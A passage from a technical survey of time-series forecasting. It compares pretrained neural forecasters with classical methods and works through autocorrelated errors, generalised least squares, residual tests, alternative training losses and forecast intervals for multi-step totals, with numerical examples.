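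Jerome and Simon's classical models were weak. They fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most 200 recent values and capped the seasonal period at 24 steps. Data recorded every 15 minutes has 96 steps in a day, so these models fitted a six-hour cycle to about two days of history. On weekly flu data, they fitted a 24-week cycle instead of a yearly one. The pretrained models always led on 16 datasets, including all three that were weekly flu data or recorded every 15 minutes. The boosted trees used undifferenced values, so they could not follow a trend beyond its past range. Jerome and Simon acknowledge that better-tuned baselines might catch up earlier.

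They also reduced each collection to one series by standardising and averaging up to 50 series (more for some M4 data). Averaging 50 series with independent noise cuts the noise to about a seventh, so the result is much smoother than the individual series a forecaster would face. For the US economic data, the result is an average of different indicators, and nobody needs to forecast that average. The study covers older pretrained models and does not include TimesFM.

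Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model if a series has fewer than 700 training values and some seasonality. On the ten datasets that fit this description, with less than 20% of the history, the simpler methods were less accurate on four and had too little data to fit on the other six. With the full history, the simpler methods were more accurate on four of the ten. For other series, Jerome and Simon could not reliably predict which method would be more accurate from features such as length and seasonal strength, and they recommend a small trial. Further training on the user's own data rarely helped. A light form of this training, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, reduced the error by more than 5% on 3 datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11.

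### Cost and licence

Pretrained forecasters are no longer slow to use. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on seasonal series of 96 values. Automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, and TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary 12-thread processor. Exponential smoothing took 0.11 seconds and Theta took 0.01. TimesFM-3 needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory for its weights, even to forecast a single series.

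Its licence allows only non-commercial use. A business could use TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2, whose weights have permissive licences, but in the simulations the worst cases for both were about as bad as ARIMA's or worse.

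## Correlated errors in training and in residual checks

The squared-error loss used to train most forecasters ignores the order of the rows, so it does not measure any pattern in the errors over time. Econometricians had tests and corrections for such patterns decades before anyone trained large neural networks on windows of time-series data. Whether someone using a network still needs these tools depends mostly on the network's inputs and how far ahead it forecasts.

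### What squared error leaves out

Suppose the training errors, listed in e, follow a joint normal distribution. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of errors elsewhere. The model that makes the data most likely is the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln|\Sigma|$$

If the errors are uncorrelated and share one variance, the first term is the sum of squared errors times a constant, so squared-error training finds the most likely model. If they are correlated, products of different errors appear as well. For two errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.7, the first term is proportional to

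$$\frac{e_1^2 - 1.4\,e_1 e_2 + e_2^2}{0.51}$$

If two consecutive errors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7, generalized least squares, which accounts for the correlation, gives a loss of 4.7 for errors of 2 and 2, and 26.7 for errors of 2 and −2. The ordinary sum of squares is 8 in both cases. When consecutive errors tend to have the same sign, two misses in the same direction are weaker evidence against a model than two misses in opposite directions.

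Runs also reduce how much the data can teach. The variance of an average of n values with variance $\sigma^2$, whose correlation k steps apart is $\rho^k$, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\Big]$$

With $\rho = 0.7$ and n = 100, the bracket is 5.5. Dividing 100 by 5.5 gives the effective sample size, the earlier figure of about 18 independent values. If the standard deviation is 10, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.0, but the correct one is 2.35. A 95% interval based on the usual formula would contain the true mean only about 60% of the time.

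### Generalised least squares

Generalised least squares minimises $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$ instead of the plain sum of squares. In practice, this means transforming the data until the errors are white and then using ordinary least squares. Take a regression of sales on price, $y_t = a + b x_t + e_t$, in which each error is $\rho$ times the previous one plus a fresh shock $\varepsilon_t$. Subtracting $\rho$ times the previous row gives

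$$y_t - \rho y_{t-1} = a(1-\rho) + b\,(x_t - \rho x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The errors in this equation are uncorrelated, so least squares works as intended. Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, and the Cochrane–Orcutt method of 1949 estimates it in a loop:

1. Fit the regression by ordinary least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Regress each residual on the one before it to estimate $\rho$.
3. Subtract $\rho$ times the previous value from every y and every x.
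4. Refit on the transformed data, recompute the residuals from the original data, and repeat until $\rho$ settles.

If the residuals are 2, 1, 2, −1, −2, −2, the estimate in step 2 is 8/14, or 0.57. A sales figure of 50 that follows one of 48 then becomes 50 − 0.57 × 48 = 22.6.

*Adjusting for Autocorrelated Errors in Neural Networks for Time Series* (Sun, Lang and Boning, 2021) reviews the variants of the Cochrane–Orcutt method. Cochrane–Orcutt discards the first observation, which matters in small samples, while the Prais–Winsten method rescales and keeps it. The iterative estimation can also settle on a poor value of $\rho$, so the Hildreth–Lu method tries a grid of values and keeps the best. A regression with ARMA errors is more general, since it lets the errors follow any ARMA process and estimates all the coefficients together.

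The benefit of the correction depends on what the forecaster is estimating. It barely helps with the mean in the example above, raising the effective sample size from 18.1 to 18.5. But when the forecaster is estimating the effect of an input that is uncorrelated over time, such as randomly timed promotions, it cuts the variance of the estimate to about a third. The correction also improves the forecasts directly, because the last error helps predict the next. If the regression was 10 too low today and $\rho$ is 0.7, tomorrow's forecast should be 7 higher than the regression alone gives, and the following day's 4.9 higher.

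### The Ljung–Box test and the tests that rely on it

The Durbin–Watson statistic checks residuals for correlation at lag 1 only. The Ljung–Box test covers several lags at once. With $r_k$ the residual autocorrelation at lag k and m the number of lags, it computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

For white noise, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, less one for each fitted autoregressive or moving-average weight. If the true process has weights of 0.5 on lag 1 and 0.3 on lag 2, but the forecaster fits only lag 1, the fitted weight is about 0.71 and the first three residual autocorrelations are about −0.21, 0.19 and 0.03. With 100 observations, Q over these three lags is 8.7, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test correctly rejects the model.

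Other classical tools depend on the residuals passing this check. The usual standard error of a regression weight and the test for whether a lag matters both assume uncorrelated errors. To judge whether past values of one series, x, improve forecasts of another, y, beyond what y's own past provides, the Granger-causality test compares the squared residuals of two regressions, one with the lags of x and one without.

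Too few lags of y can make this test misleading. Suppose y follows the two-lag process above, and x is a bulletin that reports yesterday's y with tiny errors. The bulletin cannot cause y, but its lag 1 is nearly a copy of y two days earlier, so adding it to a one-lag regression cuts the residual variance by about 9%. With 100 observations, the test statistic is around 10, against a threshold of 3.9, and the bulletin appears to cause y. Correlation in the one-lag regression's residuals is a warning sign that a lag is missing, and the apparent effect disappears once the regression includes the second lag of y.

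### One-step forecasts with enough lags

Networks lose nothing here if they predict the next value from a window that contains everything in the past that helps to predict it. The best forecast under squared error is then the average of the next value given the whole past. Its error has mean zero whatever that past was, and the past includes all the earlier errors, so the error is uncorrelated with them.

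The matrix $\Sigma$ is then diagonal, and generalised least squares only needs to correct for changes in variance. A linear autoregression fitted on such windows also has valid standard errors in large samples. Adding lags removes correlation from the errors, as Cochrane–Orcutt does in a regression on outside inputs. The supervised framing doesn't by itself prevent the use of these tools.

Trained networks often leave correlation in their residuals. In Berger's simulation, a test still found autocorrelation in the residuals of the LSTM and the GRU, although both can represent the process that generated the data. Zheng, Choi and Sun (2023), in *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, plotted the one-step residuals of DeepAR on two hourly M4 series and found clear correlation at lag 1.

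### Short windows and missing inputs

A window that is too short leaves correlated errors, as in the two-lag example, and the obvious remedy is to lengthen it. Missing inputs are harder to fix. Sun and colleagues give the example of household electricity use, where the public benchmark datasets leave out temperature. A cold spell pushes the errors in the same direction for days. Lags absorb part of the effect, since yesterday's high load already reflects the cold, but not all of it. Sensor drift has a similar effect when readings come faster than the drift changes.

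Scaling can also remove an input the network needed. In the earlier AR(1) example, instance normalisation hid the level of the series. Because the level persists from day to day, the resulting errors will too.

### Why multi-step errors are always correlated

A short derivation gives the size of the correlation that overlapping targets cause, even in a perfect model. Write a stationary series as its mean plus a weighted sum of current and past shocks, which is possible for any such series without a perfectly predictable part:

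$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \psi_j e_{t-j}, \qquad \psi_0 = 1$$

For an AR(1) process with weight 0.7, $\psi_j$ is $0.7^j$. At time t, the shocks up to $e_t$ have happened, and the best guess for every later one is zero. The forecast of $y_{t+h}$ therefore keeps only the terms with shocks up to time t. The error is what remains:

$$y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h} = e_{t+h} + \psi_1 e_{t+h-1} + \dots + \psi_{h-1} e_{t+1}$$

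The h-step forecast error is a weighted sum of the latest h shocks, an MA(h−1) process. Errors from forecasts made k days apart are generally correlated when k is less than h, because they share h − k shocks, and uncorrelated otherwise. For three-step forecasts of the AR(1) series, the error is $e_{t+3} + 0.7e_{t+2} + 0.49e_{t+1}$, with an autocorrelation of 0.60 at lag 1, 0.28 at lag 2 and zero after that. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the multivariate version of this result. Each extra step adds a nonnegative term to the expected squared error, so it never falls as the horizon grows, and it levels off at the variance of the series.

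These correlations distort the usual standard errors. If a forecaster regresses $y_{t+3}$ directly on $y_t$, the true standard error of the weight is about 1.46 times the one that regression software prints by default.

Cochrane–Orcutt makes the estimate worse. For two steps ahead, the right weight on $y_t$ is 0.49, and ordinary least squares finds it given enough data. The residuals have a lag-1 correlation of 0.47, so Cochrane–Orcutt subtracts 0.47 times the previous row. This brings the previous row's error into the equation, and that error contains the shock $e_t$, which is also part of the input $y_t$. Because the input and the error are now correlated, one round of the method gives a weight of about 0.19, however long the series is. Forecasters therefore keep the ordinary least squares estimate and correct only its standard error, by adding the first $h - 1$ covariances as the Diebold–Mariano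 test does.

### Learning the correlation along with the weights

Sun and colleagues adapted Cochrane–Orcutt to neural networks with one-step targets. Their first attempt copied the loop, alternating between training the network and re-estimating $\rho$, and the networks would not train properly. So they made $\rho$ a trainable parameter, which gradient descent adjusts together with the network's weights, and kept it between −1 and 1. They also replaced the difference between two network outputs with a single output computed from transformed inputs:

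$$y_t - \rho y_{t-1} = f(y_{t-1} - \rho y_{t-2},\; \dots,\; y_{t-W} - \rho y_{t-W-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

W is the window length, and the training mean replaces the oldest value needed, which lies outside the window. With $\rho = 0.6$, the last two values of the window 104, 106, 105, 108, 110 become 108 − 0.6 × 105 = 45 and 110 − 0.6 × 108 = 45.2. If the network outputs 41, the forecast is 41 + 0.6 × 110 = 107.

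They tested six network designs on 17 datasets, averaging five runs of each combination. The method did worse than ordinary training in only four of the 102 combinations, and a search over settings turned three of those into small wins. The average error fell by 32.4% for the LSTM and by 5.8% for AGCRN, a more specialised recurrent network for traffic. Enlarging the LSTM on the traffic data reduced both the learned $\rho$ and the benefit, as expected if part of the correlation came from a network too small for the task.

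The largest gains probably have little to do with correlated errors. The method partially differences the data, with $\rho = 0$ leaving it raw and $\rho = 1$ differencing it fully. On daily M4 series, the LSTM's relative error fell from 0.889 to 0.043, where 1 is the error from always forecasting the test-period mean. An LSTM that barely beats the mean has failed to follow the level of the series, and any differencing would have eased that problem. However, the learned $\rho$ did better than full differencing in the four cases where Sun and colleagues compared them.

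They also proposed a rule for deciding when a network needs the adjustment. Among their unadjusted runs, 5% had a residual correlation above 0.928, so they use 0.928 as the 5% significance threshold. This is a mistake, because the threshold should be based on the correlations white noise would produce, not on those that networks typically leave behind. With 1,000 test values, the correlation in white noise usually stays within about ±0.06. Their rule would not flag a residual correlation of 0.8, even though each error would then predict 64% of the variance of the next one.

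### A covariance across consecutive windows

Zheng and colleagues' method is closer to generalised least squares. They worked with DeepAR and a transformer, both of which output a mean and a standard deviation for the next value. They group D consecutive windows from one series and score the D one-step forecasts jointly, using the normal likelihood with a full covariance matrix, whereas ordinary training scores each forecast separately.

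At every step, a small extra network builds the correlation part of this matrix as a weighted average of four fixed patterns. In three of the patterns the correlation fades, each at a different speed, and the fourth has no correlation. The weights come from the forecaster's hidden state, so the correlation can change with the time of day. On one hourly M4 series, it was stronger at 4 p.m. than at 6 a.m.

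The method then uses the learned correlation to correct each new forecast. Suppose the network forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the last outcome was 2 standard deviations above its forecast, and the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5. Using only that last error, the corrected mean is 100 + 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 110, and the standard deviation falls to 8.7. For later steps, the method draws a random error, treats it as observed and repeats the correction.

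Across nine datasets, this lowered the continuous ranked probability score by an average of 8.8% for DeepAR and 9.8% for the transformer. The gain ranged from zero on daily Uber trips to 26% on quarterly economic data. It was larger for the 90% quantile (12.4%) than for the median (7.4%), so the uncertainty estimates improved more than the central forecasts.

But the networks saw very little history. Zheng and colleagues set the window equal to the forecast horizon, which was 24 hours for road traffic and eight quarters for the quarterly data. A 24-hour window excludes the same hour last week. They didn't test whether a longer window alone would have removed the correlation. The four patterns also allow only positive correlation, so the method could not represent the correlation of −0.21 left by the one-lag model above.

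*Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (2024) extends the correction to several series at once, with mixed results. On exchange rates, the correction cut a transformer's error score from 0.180 to 0.144, but a classical vector autoregression had a lower score of 0.130. On solar power, the correction made one of the two networks worse.

### Training on transformed targets

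The errors within a single multi-output forecast are correlated too. In the AR(1) example, the first- and second-step errors have a correlation of 0.57 because both contain the first shock. Since 2024, several papers have argued that this correlation makes squared error the wrong training loss.

*FreDF* (2024) proposes comparing forecast and outcome after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the H future values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. On the Weather data, 37.5% of the correlations between future steps, given the inputs, exceeded 0.3. After the transform, only 3.6% exceeded even 0.1. The loss sums the absolute errors of the wave coefficients, usually with some squared error mixed in. With iTransformer as the network, this loss lowered squared error by 2.7% on ETTh1, 3.4% on Electricity, 5.5% on ETTm1 and 9.6% on Weather, averaged over the four standard horizons.

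The transform alone cannot be the reason, because it leaves the sum of squares unchanged (Parseval's theorem). For example, errors of 2 and 2 become 2.83 and 0, and the squares of each pair add up to 8. *FreDN* (2025) shows that the squared losses before and after the transform, and their gradients, differ only by a constant factor, and *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* (2024) proves the same for rainfall maps. The change comes from using absolute errors on the coefficients. *FreDF* uses them for stability, because low frequencies have much larger coefficients than high ones. But absolute errors also reduce the influence of extreme values, which can help a network whether or not its errors are correlated.

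*FreDF* also describes squared error as biased. Its value does differ from the true likelihood when future steps are correlated, but the forecasts that minimise it on average are still the correct conditional means. This is true for any valid weighting matrix, including the identity matrix behind plain squared error. For a single linear layer fitted exactly by least squares, the weighting makes no difference, because every output has the same inputs. A better weighting can help only if data are limited or the network's outputs share weights that cannot fit every step well.

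*Time-o1* (2025), from the same group, criticises *FreDF* because Fourier coefficients become uncorrelated only as the horizon grows without limit. It instead uses principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of future steps that vary most in the training data, and trains mainly on the largest ones. When *Time-o1* re-ran *FreDF* on iTransformer, the gains were smaller than before, at 1.5% on ETTm1 and 4.5% on Weather.

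An ablation in *Time-o1* also weakens the case for decorrelation. Replacing the principal components with random combinations, which do not remove correlation, still produced 44% to 63% of the full gain on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, ETTm1, it made the forecasts slightly worse.

*Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025), or QDF, objects that both transforms remove the overall correlation between future values, whereas the likelihood requires removing the correlation that remains once the inputs are known. QDF returns to the weighted loss $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$ and learns the matrix. It trains the network briefly on one part of the training data, measures the loss on another part, and adjusts the matrix to lower that loss in the next round of training.

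| Training loss | ETTm1 | ETTh1 | Electricity | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.175 | 0.246 |
| FreDF | 0.375 | 0.432 | 0.168 | 0.244 |
| Time-o1 | 0.372 | 0.437 | 0.167 | 0.245 |
| QDF, unequal weights for the steps only | 0.375 | 0.443 | 0.166 | 0.244 |
| QDF, correlations only | 0.372 | 0.442 | 0.166 | 0.245 |
| QDF, both | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.165 | 0.242 |

*Mean squared error of the TQNet transformer with 96 past values, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps; lower is better.*

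QDF's gains range from 1.3% to 5.7%. On the Electricity dataset, weighting the forecast steps unequally while ignoring their correlation achieved nine-tenths of the improvement. QDF learns the weighting matrix that trains the network best rather than estimating the error covariance, so a user cannot read the correlations from the matrix.

In *DistDF*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection about conditioning on the inputs, and instead add a penalty when the joint mean and covariance of past values and forecasts differ from those of past values and outcomes. This pushes single-number forecasts to vary as much as the outcomes, although they should vary less. In the AR(1) example, the best one-step forecast has a squared error of 0.51 times the variance of the series. Scaling up the forecasts to vary as much as the outcomes would raise that to 0.60. Wang and colleagues keep squared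 error in the loss, which limits this increase.

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing that squared error works worse the more predictable a series is, whatever the network. Its measure of the harm grows at each step by half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance of the series and the one-step error variance, or 0.34 for the AR(1) example. But this measure compares the joint distribution of the values with what independent values would give, and it ignores the window the network receives. By this measure, the harm should be unlimited for a pure sine wave, yet each value of a sine wave is a fixed weighted sum of the two before it, so ordinary least squares on two lags forecasts it perfectly. In the paper's experiments, a transformer trained with squared error did fit pure waves badly, while a network trained with a Fourier loss fit them well,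 which suggests that such networks are difficult to train. The paper's own loss gave better results in 55 of 60 comparisons across five networks, and cut iTransformer's squared error by 5.2% on average over 11 datasets.

*Decorrelating the Future* (2026) applies the Fourier idea across sensors as well as time. *Deep Time-series Forecasting Needs Kernelized Moment Balancing* (2026) argues that earlier losses match only some features of the distribution. *CoRe* (2026) adds penalties on how the forecasts of different series relate to each other.

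Together, the results suggest that changing the loss gives a small real gain, typically a few percent, but they do not settle why. The comparisons share weaknesses with the other long-horizon tests. *FreDF*, *Time-o1* and QDF all gave the networks only 96 past values, and a short window is itself a source of correlated errors. *FreDF* and *Time-o1* also tuned the learning rate with the new loss but left the baselines at their published settings. Brigato and colleagues found that tuning alone can produce gains of this size.

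### Testing a network's residuals

A forecaster can run the Ljung–Box test on a network's residuals. The residuals should come from one-step forecasts on held-out data, because an overfitted network's training residuals are too small and can look less correlated than its real forecast errors. They should be in time order, with each series tested separately. Since the network didn't fit its weights to the held-out data, the chi-squared distribution keeps all m degrees of freedom. If the network forecasts many steps at once, the first step of each output is the one-step forecast.

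Without adjustment, the test would reject a perfect model when run on later outputs. With 200 three-step errors from the AR(1) example, Q over the first two lags would be about 90, compared with a threshold of 5.99. For an h-step forecast, only correlations at lag h and beyond are evidence of a flaw in the model.

Residual test results need more careful reading for pooled models. Out of 1,000 series with perfect forecasts, about 50 will fail a 5% test by chance. On a series with 18,000 hourly values, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, although using it would remove only 0.04% of the error variance. The size of the correlation is more useful than the test result. The square of the lag-1 correlation $\rho$ is roughly the share of the error variance that could be removed by adding $\rho$ times the last residual to the next forecast. At $\rho = 0.3$ that share is 9%, a worthwhile gain that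 a forecaster can confirm on further held-out data.

The Ljung–Box test detects only linear dependence. A forecaster can look for other patterns by training a small second model to predict the residuals from the window, much as the ARIMA hybrids do.

When an ARIMA model fails a residual test, the residual autocorrelations usually indicate how to fix it. A single spike at lag 1 points to a missing moving-average term, and a spike at lag 12 in monthly data points to a missing seasonal term. The same spike in a network's residuals could come from a window that is too short, a missing calendar input, too few hidden units, training that stopped early, or a scaling step that removed the level. The forecaster has to try fixes for these one at a time and compare held-out errors.

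## Forecast intervals and the correlation between forecast errors

A shop that orders three weeks of stock at once needs a forecast interval for the three-week total. The weekly intervals aren't enough to calculate it, because errors in neighbouring weeks usually have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling. An ARIMA model gives the correlation between these errors along with its forecasts. Most current networks give only the weekly intervals, so the forecaster has to estimate the correlation some other way.

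### Variances and covariances from one set of weights

An h-step forecast error, as derived earlier, is a weighted sum of the h shocks that arrive after the forecast date, with weights $\psi_0 = 1$, $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and so on. Write $E_h$ for this error and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the shocks. Then

$$\text{Var}(E_h) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \psi_j^2, \qquad \text{Cov}(E_h, E_{h+k}) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \psi_j\,\psi_{j+k}$$

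*Forecasting of stationary and ARIMA processes* (Dufour, 2008) derives both formulas. In the AR(1) example, the coefficient is 0.7 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 2. The weights on the shocks are 1, 0.7 and 0.49, so the error variances at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 4 × (1 + 0.49) = 5.96 and 4 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.24) = 6.92. The covariance between the errors at steps 1 and 2 is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

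| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.96 |
| Step 2 | 2.8 | 5.96 | 4.17 |
| Step 3 | 1.96 | 4.17 | 6.92 |

*Variances (diagonal) and covariances of the forecast errors.*

The variance of the three-step total is the sum of all nine entries, 34.74, which gives a standard deviation of 5.89. Treating the steps as independent means adding only the diagonal entries, which gives a variance of 16.88, a standard deviation of 4.11 and an interval 30% too narrow. After a last value of 110, the three forecasts add up to 315.3. The correct 95% interval runs from 303.8 to 326.9, while the narrow one runs from 307.3 to 323.4 and would contain the total only 83% of the time. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the three single-step intervals gives an interval 20% too wide.

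Textbooks on stock control often recommend a cruder shortcut, multiplying the one-step variance by the number of steps. Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021) criticise it in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*. Here it gives a variance of 12 and an interval 41% too narrow. On a random walk over six steps, the true variance of the total is 91 times the one-step variance, so the shortcut gives an interval about a quarter of the right width. In a moving-average model with $\theta = -0.5$, by contrast, neighbouring errors partly cancel, and treating the errors at three steps as independent makes the interval 53% too wide.

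When no convenient formula is available, a forecaster can estimate a prediction interval for a total by simulation. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* does this for six months of Australian gas production, drawing 10,000 future paths from an exponential smoothing model and adding up each one. The average simulated total, 281.7, is close to the sum of the monthly forecasts, 281.8, and the middle 80% of the totals run from 263 to 301.

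### Impulse responses and several series

The weights $\psi_j$ are also the impulse response of the series, the path its values follow after a one-unit shock. In a vector autoregression, each $\psi_j$ becomes a matrix whose entries give the effect of a shock to one series on another.

Suppose series A follows the AR(1) model above. Series B, measured from its mean, is half its own last value plus 0.3 times A's last value plus a shock. A one-unit shock to A raises B by 0.3 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.33 after three. If the shocks to A and B have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the two series' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 one step ahead and 0.59 two steps ahead. An interval for A plus B two steps ahead would be 21% too narrow if the forecaster treated these errors as uncorrelated.

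When shocks are correlated, the forecaster needs a further assumption, such as which series reacts first, to interpret the responses as causal. With a network, the forecaster can only roughly approximate these responses by raising the last input by one unit, running the network again and comparing the two forecasts. The difference depends on the rest of the input window and may not double when the change in the input doubles.

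### When classical intervals fail

The variance formulas account only for future shocks. They treat the model, its weights and the noise level as known, and they assume that the series will keep behaving as it has. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests. For exponential smoothing, Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers) that 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of held-out outcomes.

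Estimation error alone can make a forecast interval too narrow. With 50 observations, the standard error of the AR(1) weight is about 0.1. A forecaster who estimates 0.6 instead of 0.7 would calculate a standard deviation of 5.44 for the three-step total, which is 8% too small, and would also have the wrong central forecast. Choosing the wrong number of lags adds further error, as does a change in the process. Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic ARIMA's intervals contained too few outcomes at long horizons, even on simulated data.

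### Separate quantiles for each step

*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 as models that return only quantiles for each future step. These quantiles are enough to build an interval for any single step, but not for the total over several steps. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that joint distributions can have the same distribution at every step and still give different probabilities for events that involve several steps.

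In the AR(1) example, the standard deviations of the three errors are 2, 2.44 and 2.63, and the standard deviation of their total is 5.89. The total's standard deviation would be 7.07 if the errors always rose and fell together, and zero if they offset each other exactly, which is possible with these three values. The quantiles for each step would be the same in all three cases.

Even the central forecast of a total can be wrong. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and five units on the other 40%. The median for every day is zero, so the seven daily medians add up to zero, but average weekly sales are 14.

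The same difficulty affects the peak load over a day, the date when a machine's vibration first passes a safety limit, and the length of a pollution episode. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that treating steps as independent usually understates how long such episodes last, because high values in a positively correlated series come in runs. Extreme outcomes are a separate problem, because a network trained on quantiles from 10% to 90% gives no direct estimate of the 97.5% quantile required for a 95% interval.

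Developers have good reasons to accept these limits. The original Chronos sampled whole paths, but its successors return quantiles because this made them faster and more accurate on the standard benchmarks, which score each step separately.

### Sampled paths

DeepAR's forecasts preserve the correlation between steps because each value it draws becomes its next input. If an AR(1) model sampled the same way draws 110 for the first step instead of the central 107, its distribution for the second step centres on 107 instead of 104.9, so high first values tend to lead to high second ones. The user can add up each sampled path and read a forecast interval for the total from the sorted sums, or take the maximum of each path to forecast the peak. Salinas and colleagues describe using the paths to forecast sums over any part of the forecast period.

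The number of sampled paths limits the precision of the interval. With 1,000 paths from the AR(1) example, the upper end of the 95% interval for the three-step total has a standard error of about 0.5. Correlation between the network's one-step errors, which Zheng and colleagues found in DeepAR, is a more serious problem. Ordinary sampling draws each shock independently, so the sampled totals vary too little when the errors are positively correlated.

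Other networks generate the whole path at once. PathFM, a model by Yao and colleagues, starts from random noise with the same shape as the future values and turns it into a path in one or two steps. Each new draw of noise gives another path.

### Adding the correlation with a copula

A forecaster who has only quantiles can supply the missing correlation separately. By Sklar's theorem, a joint distribution splits into the distribution of each variable and a copula, a function that describes how their ranks move together. With a Gaussian copula, the procedure for the AR(1) example goes as follows:

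1. Estimate the correlations between the errors at different steps, here 0.57 for steps 1 and 2, 0.37 for steps 1 and 3, and 0.65 for steps 2 and 3.
2. Draw three normal numbers with those correlations, for example 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2.
3. Convert them to probability levels, here 84%, 73% and 58%.
4. Read the value at each level from the network's quantiles for that step, which gives 109.0, 106.4 and 104.0.

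Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives as many paths as the user wants. The correlations have to come from a source other than the quantile forecasts. Using the autocorrelations of the series, 0.7 and 0.49, would slightly overstate them, because the last observed value is already known and accounts for part of the similarity between future values. In this example, the interval for the total would be about 4% too wide, which is a much smaller error than assuming independence would cause.

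The documentation of Nixtla's NeuralForecast software describes this method and the Schaake shuffle, which draws values for each step and reorders them so that their ranks follow those in past stretches of the series. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) and similar work extend the idea to pretrained models. That paper uses copulas to link both steps and series without any retraining. By contrast, TACTiS-2, a transformer reviewed in *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), learns the copula itself, separately from the distribution at each step.

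Yao and colleagues tested how much paths generated directly by a model improve on paths built by adding dependence to quantile forecasts. Their benchmark covers 94 forecasting tasks and scores the paths themselves, their totals, their maxima and the time when they first cross a threshold. For the quantile models, they tried several assumptions about dependence between time steps, including independence, perfect correlation and a copula based on the lag-1 correlation of the history.

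| Model | Output | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| PathFM (300 million parameters) | Paths | 0.546 |
| TimesFM-3 | Quantiles, dependence added | 0.545 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles, dependence added | 0.527 |
| Toto 2.0 | Quantiles, dependence added | 0.498 |
| Sundial | Paths | 0.401 |

*Higher is better.*

PathFM and TimesFM-3 are practically tied. Each quantile model's score uses whichever added form of dependence worked best among those the researchers tried. This makes the score slightly too favorable, since a user would have to choose one in advance. Still, a model that forecasts each step well and gets its correlation from a simple copula can compete with one trained to generate paths. Sundial generates paths but came last because its single-step distributions are poor.

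### Correlation between series

A vector autoregression with 100 series and four lags has 40,100 coefficients, and the covariance matrix of its shocks has another 5,050 distinct entries. Neural methods for many series mostly try to reduce these counts. *FaCoDiff* (2026) reviews several of them.

One common design describes the covariance of the errors with a few shared factors plus separate noise for each series. For 100 series and five factors, the network produces 600 numbers at each step instead of the 5,050 in a full covariance matrix. A factor might represent the morning rush hour, which affects many road sensors at once. The network can change the factors with the time of day, whereas a standard vector autoregression has one fixed covariance matrix. Deep Factors, an older model, uses a network for patterns that all series share and a small probabilistic model for what is specific to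 each.

Deep state-space models keep more of the classical tools. A state-space model describes a series through hidden quantities, such as its level and seasonal pattern, that change over time with random shocks. Exponential smoothing can be written this way. In the deep version, a neural network sets the parameters. If the model is linear with normal shocks, standard formulas give the forecast variance at each step and the covariances between steps. Forecasters can use these to calculate an interval for a total over several steps, provided the linear structure suits the data.

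*Teger* (2026) uses the road map to constrain traffic forecasts. It combines learned covariance over time with a structure in which sensors interact directly only if the map connects them, so distant sensors are correlated only through the roads between them. These models take the covariance that Zheng and colleagues used in training and extend it to forecasts across series.

### Coverage of pretrained networks

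All of these methods start from correct intervals for single steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five pretrained forecasters on six datasets at horizons of up to 64 steps. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, they compared the stated level with the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted value, and averaged the differences into a calibration error.

The error was between 1 and 8 percentage points on five of the datasets and between 15 and 26 on monthly patent counts, where all the models' intervals were too narrow. On most datasets it grew with the distance from the last observation, but for hourly review counts it stayed flat. For review counts, M5 sales and daily crime reports, it was still around 5 points or less at step 64.

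Some models made the intervals worse by forecasting recursively. They forecast a block of steps, append the median to the window as if it were observed, and forecast the next block. In the AR(1) example with blocks of one step, every step's forecast would have a standard deviation of 2, although the true standard deviation rises to 2.8. Far from the last observation, an 80% interval would contain only 64% of outcomes.

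Adler and colleagues compared two better methods for forecasting 256 steps, one that extends a separate copy of the window with each quantile forecast and one that samples paths. Both gave intervals that were too narrow, especially with shorter blocks. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the coverage of the copying method's intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low, while sampling paths did better. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast long horizons without feeding values back, tended to be better calibrated than either method.

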